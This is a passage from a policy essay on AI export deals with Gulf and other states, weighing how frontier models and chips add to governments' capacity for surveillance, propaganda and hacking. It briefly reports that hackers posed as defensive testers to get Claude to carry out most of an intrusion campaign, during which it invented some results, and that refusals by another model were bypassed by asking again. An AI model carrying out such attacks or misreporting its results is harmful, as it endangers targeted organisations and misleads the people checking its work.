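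The table covers 17 countries with announced partnerships, two of which have lost their data-centre projects. It covers only part of the programme and leaves out some of the Stargate projects. The ratings come from the 2025 edition of Freedom House's annual survey.

| Rating | Country | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Estonia, Greece, Italy, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago | Education tools |
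| Free | Germany, Iceland, Malta | Model access |
| Free | Argentina, Australia | Planned computing capacity |
| Free | Chile | Training for civil servants; other uses still exploratory |
| Free | Britain | Exploratory model access; OpenAI shelved the computing project |
| Free | Norway | OpenAI withdrew from the computing project |
| Partly Free | Jordan | Education tools |
| Partly Free | Singapore | Investment in its AI sector |
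| Not Free | Kazakhstan | Education tools |
| Not Free | United Arab Emirates | Computing capacity, model access and education tools |

Thirteen of the 17 countries are Free, two are Partly Free and two are Not Free, so OpenAI mostly works with democracies. But the Emirates, which are not a democracy, are the only country in the table to get all three kinds of goods, and their first cluster alone is to have a gigawatt of capacity. The number of partnerships is a poor guide to where the computing power goes, because a chatbot for Slovak pupils and a data centre for an Emirati state-backed company each count as one.

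Some partners are not governments. In Italy the partner is the national conference of university rectors, and the Australian data centre belongs to a private company. Countries that work with an AI company can also still face US restrictions. Kazakhstan is in OpenAI's education programme, but Meinhardt and colleagues report that US export controls on Nvidia chips delayed its first supercomputer.

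OpenAI has not published a rule for choosing partners that would explain this list. Its July principles for national-security work come closest, but they mostly don't cover school chatbots or data centres. Otherwise, the choice seems to depend on which governments ask, which can pay, and what the US government allows.

### The projects in Britain and Norway

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025 and Stargate UK that September, both with the British data-centre company Nscale. It has since pulled out of both. Meinhardt and colleagues call the withdrawal from the UK project unilateral and a sharp blow to the country's sovereign AI ambitions. They suggest OpenAI may be retreating from its data-centre model generally, or showing financial discipline before it goes public.

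Neither explanation has much to do with politics, and OpenAI also distanced itself from some large projects in the United States, so the cuts do not show that the company prefers monarchies. But a monarchy with cheap energy and a state-backed builder is a convenient place for a data centre. When OpenAI cut back, the two European democracies lost their projects while the Emirati one went ahead. A company that chooses partners partly on cost will end up working with more autocracies than one would expect from its stated values.

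Host governments that rely on a foreign supplier are exposed to changes in its plans, even when relations are good. Britain's partner was a friendly company from an allied country, and no export order or human-rights dispute got in the way, but the company changed plans on which a national project depended.

### What "democratic AI" means

Nvidia markets sovereign AI in terms of infrastructure and culture, with little ideology. OpenAI calls its product "democratic AI", but Stargate's first major foreign partner was the UAE, which is not a democracy.

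"Democratic AI" can mean at least two things. It can describe where the technology comes from, in which case an Emirati data centre full of American models qualifies however the country is governed, or it can describe how people use the technology, in which case the customer matters a great deal. OpenAI's definition at the launch was closer to the second meaning, because it included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. A product sold to an absolute monarchy meets that definition only if something stops the monarchy from misusing it. The contracts might do so, but they are not public.

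There is still a reasonable case for the first meaning. The UAE was going to get AI from some supplier. An American one has published red lines and answers to journalists, courts and Congress, while a Chinese one would probably ask fewer questions about dissidents. On this view, the American product is the better outcome even if the UAE isn't democratic. But "democratic AI" is a misleading name for this argument, which only defends the American product as the lesser evil.

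### Whether engagement makes governments more liberal

Meinhardt and colleagues report that OpenAI has answered questions about the UAE by arguing that partnerships with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal. This is a stronger claim than calling such partnerships the lesser evil.

This could happen in several ways. Residents with a good chatbot can ask about foreign elections or their own legal rights and may get fuller answers than the local press gives. Officials who work with a foreign company have to read its rules and sometimes justify themselves to it. The company can ask for more each time a contract comes up for renewal. Refusing to sell would give up all of that, and isolation has a poor record too, as Cuba and North Korea show.

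The obvious objection is that OpenAI profits from believing this. A stronger one is that the government decides which parts of the engagement to accept. It can take the permit software, decline the awkward conversations, and pass a law restricting what the chatbot tells residents. Gulf governments may also have bargaining power over the American companies that are supposed to influence them, since Gulf funds invest in those companies.

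Earlier experience is mixed on whether trade and other ties with the United States make countries freer. In 2000 President Clinton argued for admitting China to the World Trade Organization partly because trade and the internet would make the country freer. China joined in 2001 and grew much richer, but it also built the world's most elaborate system of internet censorship, and Freedom House still rates it Not Free. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after decades of close trade with the United States. Both also had large domestic protest movements, so it is hard to know how much trade contributed. The Emirates have traded with the United States and hosted American forces for decades, and Freedom House has rated them Not Free for more than 20 years.

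An experiment in Beijing is a closer comparison for a chatbot. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did little, because most students didn't use it to look for politically sensitive news. When the researchers also temporarily encouraged students to read foreign news, many kept reading it, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed. Users of a global ChatGPT in Abu Dhabi might behave more like the students who were only given access, unless they already want to ask it about politics. But a chatbot can bring up facts that a user wasn't looking for, which a web browser seldom does.

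The best evidence that outsiders can change a government comes from offers that depend on reform. The political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Hanno Scholtz compared 36 countries near the European Union from 1988 to 2004. Democracy improved markedly where the EU offered membership in return for political reform. Offers of partnership and cooperation without membership had no reliable effect.

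An OpenAI partnership is much more like the second kind of offer. The reward is smaller than EU membership, and the main public accounts of the Emirati deals mention no political reform that was required beforehand or that followed, though 18 months is a short time for a monarchy to change. The liberalisation argument could be right, but it is weak as things stand and shouldn't count for much in a decision to sell. OpenAI could strengthen it by naming in advance what would count as progress, such as freeing people jailed for peaceful criticism, and what it would withhold if things got worse.

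### Criticism of the American programme

Critics of the American programme mostly worry about whether it will win customers. In May 2026, Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* accepted the aim of competing with China but criticised the government for leaving the strategy to the companies. The call for proposals named no priority countries, explained its four criteria in fewer than 70 words, and never defined the national interest.

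The essay's main test is whether federal support changes the outcome. The first project that the government marketed under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, an ally where American suppliers were already well established, so the deal might well have happened without that support. The essay favours directing support to large "swing states" that could end up relying on Chinese technology, and having companies explain exactly which obstacle is blocking a sale. It acknowledges that deals needing government help are also the most likely to fail commercially.

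Other critics think Washington has been too generous to the wrong countries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, for example, warn about overly generous Gulf deals, and the current export rules partly support their concern. For now, G42 can buy advanced chips without a licence, while most buyers in Brazil, a democracy, and Thailand, a treaty ally, cannot. The risk of chips reaching China is a real concern, but this difference shows that neither democracy nor an alliance guarantees easier terms, though the closest allies, such as Australia, are already exempt.

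These two criticisms imply opposite priorities. An extra diplomat is more useful in Jakarta than in Canberra if the aim is to take markets from China, but allies should come first if the aim is to keep powerful technology among governments that answer to their voters. The founding order's goals include both stronger alliances and technological dominance, and the department has not published a way to choose between them.

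Foreign governments complain that the programme gives them little say. American companies supply the packages ready-made with an American government label, and Just Security argues that this makes them easy for advocates of sovereign AI to attack. France stored its national health data on Microsoft's cloud, faced years of controversy over possible American access, and eventually switched to a French supplier. Meinhardt and colleagues similarly argue that OpenAI's partners could become bound to US interests in order to keep their access. Just Security suggests letting the foreign government specify its needs and choose among competing American bids, which would be a clear improvement.

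The essay recommends guardrails much like those in the Gulf deals, namely customer checks, cybersecurity and measures against chip smuggling. Even this friendly critic does not ask for a human-rights condition. Such a condition has few supporters in a debate about market share because it might send a buyer to China.

The June order, which cut off two of the best models worldwide in an evening, made it harder for American diplomats to sell foreign ministers on trusted AI from the United States. The programme already offers a partial remedy, since a package may be built around an open-weight model, which Washington could not switch off.

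## How the deals change a state's capacity for misuse

A democracy and a monarchy can receive the same model under the same contract, but the harm each could do with it depends on what its police, propagandists and hackers could already do, and on how much of their work the model can take over.

### Work that used to need officials

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly twice as many informers, in a country of 16 million people. It needed so many because people had to open the letters, listen to the calls and write the reports. An intelligence service that copied 200 million text messages a day would need almost 70,000 officers working eight-hour shifts to read them all, at ten seconds per message. A language model could do the first reading, and a much smaller staff could review the messages it flagged.

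A large staff is also a risk to a ruler, because some of its members may refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces let them pass. Historians disagree about how much of this restraint was due to confused orders and how much to men who did not want to shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the need for other people's cooperation has always limited what a small group can do with a state, and that obedient AI would weaken this limit.

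The need for human staff was never a very strong limit on misuse. The Stasi lasted almost four decades, and most officials in most dictatorships do as they are told. An automated system still needs police officers to make arrests and administrators, any of whom could copy the whole archive. The jobs most likely to disappear are reading files and writing summaries. But the people who do those jobs know a great deal about what an agency is doing, and investigations such as the one into Microsoft's Israeli customer depend on some of them talking.

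### Surveillance

The best statistical evidence on AI and repression comes from China and concerns facial recognition rather than chatbots. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, matched almost three million Chinese government contracts with records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. Local police bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology curbed unrest, the economists used the weather, since people are more likely to gather on a fine day. Good weather had a smaller effect on unrest where the police had already bought more of the technology.

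The political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties that installed digital surveillance systems at different times (*To Repress or to Co-opt?*, 2021). After installing them, counties spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can identify its real opponents has less need to win everyone else's support by providing them.

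Language models extend this from faces to what people write and say. In March 2025 The Guardian and +972 reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was building its own model from about 100 billion words of Arabic, some of it intercepted, so that officers could ask questions about the people they monitored. The unit trained its own because existing models were poor at spoken dialects. Even the most innocuous feature of the reported Emirati ChatGPT, its fluency in Gulf Arabic, could therefore help with surveillance, because a model that writes the dialect well can also read it. About nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, so the country's security services would find a frontier model's ability to read Hindi and Urdu just as useful.

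The Gulf states now buying American AI have long records of watching their critics. In December 2019 The New York Times reported, citing American officials, that the Emirati government was spying on users of ToTok, a popular messaging app. The Associated Press found corporate records linking the app to G42. ToTok's founders denied the spying. American prosecutors say a Twitter engineer looked up the private data of more than 6,000 users in 2015 on behalf of the Saudi government. In August 2022 a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student with fewer than 3,000 Twitter followers, to 34 years in prison over her tweets. Later rulings cut the sentence, and she left prison in 2025. Qatar's record is thinner. The Associated Press reported in 2021 that Qatar had employed a former CIA officer to spy on football officials, though he denied doing anything illegal.

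All of this happened before ChatGPT existed, so these governments needed no AI deal to do it. A model would mostly help them analyze the data they collect. Somebody had to notice al-Shehab's account, but a model could process every post and flag all the accounts like hers.

It would also make a lot of mistakes. If a model wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, the service with 200 million messages would get 200,000 false alarms a day. The police could not check them all, and if they were careless they might arrest some of the people on the list anyway. A better model would make fewer errors, but flagging an insult to a king is not hard for a language model, and several open-weight models could probably do it nearly as well as ChatGPT.

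### Censorship and persuasion

Online propaganda also used to require many people. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that people working for the Chinese government wrote about 448 million social media posts a year while posing as ordinary citizens. The posts mostly praised the country or changed the subject and seldom argued with critics. The study was possible only because someone had leaked a district propaganda office's emails, which included posts that employees had sent in as proof of their work.

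Somebody in China has since tried to automate part of the censorship. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on an unprotected database on a Baidu server that contained 133,000 examples of content for a language model to check for sensitive topics. One was a complaint about corrupt police officers extorting business owners. A word list would probably miss that complaint if the writer avoided the obvious words, but a language model can recognise its subject. TechCrunch could not establish who had built the system.

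The two largest Gulf customers, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, have used fake accounts or hired firms that did. In 2019 Twitter removed more than 4,200 accounts run from the UAE, which mainly posted about Qatar and Yemen. That December it removed 5,929 accounts that it traced to Smaat, a Saudi marketing company, and said they were the core of a network of 88,000 accounts.

Experiments suggest that models can write such material well. Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) showed 8,221 Americans either real articles from foreign propaganda campaigns, articles on the same themes written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, or no article. About 24 per cent of those who read no article agreed with the articles' main claims, against 47 per cent of those who read the originals and almost 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's versions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss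 politics with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 50 per cent more persuasive, and a small open Llama model trained this way was about as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o then in use. The more persuasive models also made more false claims.

These participants had agreed to read or chat, whereas most people scroll past propaganda. But for a government that wants to produce more propaganda, the result for the small Llama model is the important one. A supplier's ban on influence operations is still worth having, but the government could get nearly all of what the ban withholds by downloading a free model and training it for a few weeks.

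### Cyber operations

Hacking used to require scarce experts, and the UAE hired some from the United States. Reuters revealed in 2019 that more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives had worked on Project Raven, which hacked the phones of activists, journalists and rival governments for the Emirates. One target was the human-rights campaigner Ahmed Mansoor, whom an Emirati court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2018. Lori Stroud, a former analyst at the US National Security Agency, worked on the project until she found that it was also targeting Americans. She objected, lost her access and eventually told Reuters about the project. If a model had done her job, Reuters would not have had her as a source.

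Models now do some of that job. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Claude it was doing defensive security tests, then had it carry out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. Claude found weaknesses, stole passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also invented some results, so people had to check its work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public model could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, and that a full attempt cost about £65.

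### Measuring what a deal adds

A supplier's critics should not blame a deal for harm that the state could do anyway. What the deal adds on a given harmful task is

max(0, (1 − r)D − A).

D is how well the supplied model does the task without restrictions, and r is the share of that ability lost to restrictions such as refusals, monitoring and the threat of losing the service. A is how well the best model the state could run alone does the same task. If the restricted model is worse than the state's own, the state will use its own, so the result never falls below zero.

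Applying the formula requires testing both kinds of model on the same task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, did this in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Attacking it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers gave the models initial access to the network and up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per run. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, had reached step 11.

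With D at 28.5 and A at 17, an unrestricted American model adds 11.5 steps. The table shows how restrictions would change that, assuming r reduces the number of steps proportionally.

| Share that restrictions remove | Steps left to the supplied model | Addition if the state has Kimi K3 | Addition if it has only GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.5 | 11.5 | 17.5 |
| 20% | 22.8 | 5.8 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 17.1 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
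| 60% | 11.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

If restrictions removed slightly more than 40 per cent, a deal would therefore add nothing to what a state could already do with Kimi K3. A month earlier, when the alternative was GLM-5.2, the restrictions would have had to remove about 61 per cent. Better open models reduce what a deal adds, but they don't make anyone safer, because the state can still reach step 17 on its own.

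The 40 per cent figure depends heavily on which results are counted. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If only a complete attack is useful, restrictions would have to block about 85 per cent of the closed models' successes. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the leading models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. On that measure, closed models would still add to what a state could do with Kimi K3 unless restrictions blocked every success. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than earlier open-weight models but had no verified successes on the hardest set of tasks.

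The tests also don't measure r. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, which is the right way to estimate D, but a ministry would normally get a model with the safeguards on. The Chinese campaign against 30 organisations shows that restrictions on a commercial model can fail for a while and then work, in this case because Anthropic noticed the campaign. A single number for r doesn't distinguish between refusing at once and closing an account after a few weeks. A government customer with an exception for cyber work might face a much lower r than the public does.

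The simulated network also doesn't resemble a well-run company's. It was built with a route for the attacker, and it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The 32 steps may not be equally hard, so the difference between 17 and 28.5 may be larger or smaller than it looks.

Both D and A have risen since July. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models, again without safeguards, solved a much harder simulated network in every completed run. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route, and AISI has so far published results on it only for OpenAI's models. Moonshot has released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it trained without cyber-related data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that it scored 81.0 per cent on the company's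 own hacking test, compared with 90.5 for a similar version without the precaution, but still did better than its predecessor.

It may be more useful to think of what a deal adds as a lead in time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In cyber operations, a state that gets each new frontier model therefore stays about half a year ahead of what it could download, as long as the supplier keeps delivering. AISI warns that open models may take longer to repeat the largest recent jumps.

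The formula leaves out computing power, which may be the most important part of a Gulf deal. If Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up half a byte each, one working copy needs perhaps eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The 35,000 chips Washington approved for G42 could then run more than 4,000 copies at once. No American usage policy for models would apply to those copies, although the chip licence might. A data centre can therefore add to a state's capacity for misuse even if the American models in it refuse every harmful request.

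The formula also compares one model with another, but a state can use both. For example, it could use Kimi K3 to steal documents and then ask a supplied model to translate them, which looks like a harmless request.

### What a refused state could use instead

Governments that don't train their own models mostly build on American open-weight ones. In August 2026 CNAS found that three-fifths of the foreign base models in national projects were American. Chinese models, which were almost absent before 2025, appeared in six countries. Five of these, including Egypt, Singapore and the UAE, used Alibaba's Qwen. Kazakhstan received direct technical help from 01.AI, another Chinese company, with its national model, AlemLLM, which is reportedly built on a Chinese base model that is not public.

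The index covers only projects that governments announce, so it would miss a secret police force that quietly downloaded Qwen. Actual use of Chinese models for this kind of work could be much higher than the index shows.

The UAE shows how easily a state can combine suppliers. In September 2025, only months after Stargate UAE was announced, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2-Think, a flagship national model built on Alibaba's Qwen (Chavez 2026, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*). A state that is refused a deal could also use models from other countries' projects. Of the 50 national language-model projects that Chavez counted, 43 release their weights or plan to.

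Price is no obstacle to using these models. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Safeguards are hardly an obstacle either. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

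The future supply of open-weight models is less certain. Meta has said that its Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba has signalled that it will keep more of its models closed. In a July speech, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for open source and then, in his next point, for security and control. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two.

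China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would cover restricted models that a company installs abroad, but not access over the internet or technology that is already public. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, citing an account affiliated with state television, that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. The draft would also ban the export of AI agents that serve national defence and core government affairs, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). This ban may be meant to protect systems built for the Chinese state. If so, a Chinese company could not sell copies of those systems to a foreign interior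 ministry, but could still build it a new one.

None of this can lower A. A government that has downloaded Kimi K3 keeps it, whatever Meta, Alibaba or Beijing decides next. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the danger, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, because a downloaded model is useless without chips to run it.

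### Whether refusal only moves the customer to China

Those who defend the Gulf deals as the lesser evil assume that a monarchy refused a deal will buy from China instead. In their view, refusal would ease the supplier's conscience but leave everyone else worse off, because residents would be under the same surveillance and China would gain a customer and perhaps a military partner.

Evidence on facial recognition partly supports them. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import this technology from China, especially in years of unrest. American AI exports showed no such pattern. An autocrat who wants cameras that recognise protesters already has a willing supplier. Free models are good enough for reading messages and writing propaganda, so an American refusal would also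 change little there.

The supporters' argument that a state that can't buy American AI will buy an equivalent elsewhere is much weaker where quality matters. For the hardest cyber tasks, no equivalent was available in July. If the best open models are half a year behind at hacking, a state that has to use them is also half a year behind, which gives a bank or a rival ministry a long time to repair its software.

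Chinese companies also can't easily supply substitutes for the US chips. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. That estimate is old and Chinese output has probably grown, but Washington has since agreed to let Qatar alone have up to 300,000 better chips by the end of 2028. A Gulf state that was refused US chips could still run its secret police's models on a modest cluster, but it would struggle to build the 5-gigawatt campus.

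American and Chinese suppliers are more evenly matched in technical support. A supplier that helps a ministry connect its databases for a benefits system also teaches it how to connect them for other purposes. American engineers are very good, but 01.AI's work in Kazakhstan shows that Chinese companies offer such help too.

The legitimacy a government gains from these deals is harder to weigh, and nobody has measured it. Appearing on stage with OpenAI makes a government look modern and trustworthy, which may help it attract investors and staff, and makes its AI programme harder to criticise abroad. A Chinese partner would not give it the same reputation in Washington or London. For dissidents in Abu Dhabi, this effect probably matters less than whether the police can read their messages.

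Some critics would object to a sale even if refusing it changed nothing for the residents. People generally think it wrong to sell a torturer his tools, even if he could buy them elsewhere. A supplier can reasonably refuse to help directly with repression on the same principle. The principle doesn't settle whether it may sell the same government a permit system or a school chatbot, which have legitimate uses but might be misused later.

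The case for refusing therefore depends on the product. Keeping a standard chatbot from a monarchy's civil servants would achieve little, because they could do most of the same harm with free tools. A supplier has much better reason to refuse a security service a frontier model with relaxed cyber safeguards, and the US government has better reason to hesitate over very large numbers of chips. Buyers also rarely face a strict choice between American and Chinese technology. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China but still built a national model on a downloaded Chinese one.

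### People in other countries

Much of the possible harm falls on people outside the partner state. In May 2017 hackers posted fake remarks by the emir of Qatar on the website of the country's news agency, shortly before Qatar's neighbours blockaded it. American intelligence officials told The Washington Post that the UAE had arranged the hack, which the UAE denied. Both countries now buy advanced American chips with Washington's approval. In 2022 the High Court in London allowed the satirist Ghanem al-Masarir, who lives in Britain, to sue Saudi Arabia for allegedly putting spyware on his phones. A Saudi exile in London may be more likely to be a target than most residents of Riyadh, but has no say in a contract between an American company and the Saudi government.

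Better models could make such operations cheap enough to use on minor critics. A government that once had its hackers target only a few hundred people abroad could target thousands. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-run attacks so far are easy to detect and exploit familiar weaknesses, such as old software and default passwords. Ordinary precautions still stop many of these attacks, but exiles have no security staff to take those precautions for them.

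The deals also put states without access at a disadvantage. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, but only defenders with access to the closed models can use that time. A country without access has to protect its power grid with a model several months behind the one its rival may have. Giving both countries the same models would help each defend itself, but would also help each attack the other. Which effect is larger probably depends on how quickly they can fix the vulnerabilities the models find, and poor countries tend to take longer to fix them.

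Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, writes that existing export-control agreements give clear guidance on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but none on which security uses of AI are too dangerous to supply. He suggests that states extend their controls on military end uses to destinations and users where AI might contribute to grave human rights violations. An exporting country could then stop a sale to a particular police force even if the software wasn't on a control list. Brockmann adds that this would be hard to enforce because software crosses borders without going through customs.

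Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held in June 2026 with the Carnegie Endowment, discusses a bargain in which the United States would guarantee other countries access to frontier AI in return for commitments on safety and security. Those commitments could in principle include a ban on hacking exiles, although the memo does not go into that detail. Participants doubted that other governments would trust an American guarantee, especially after the shutdown of Anthropic's models that month. They also thought the bargain would work best for countries with something to trade, such as India with its data or Brazil with its energy. It is unclear what a country with neither could offer.
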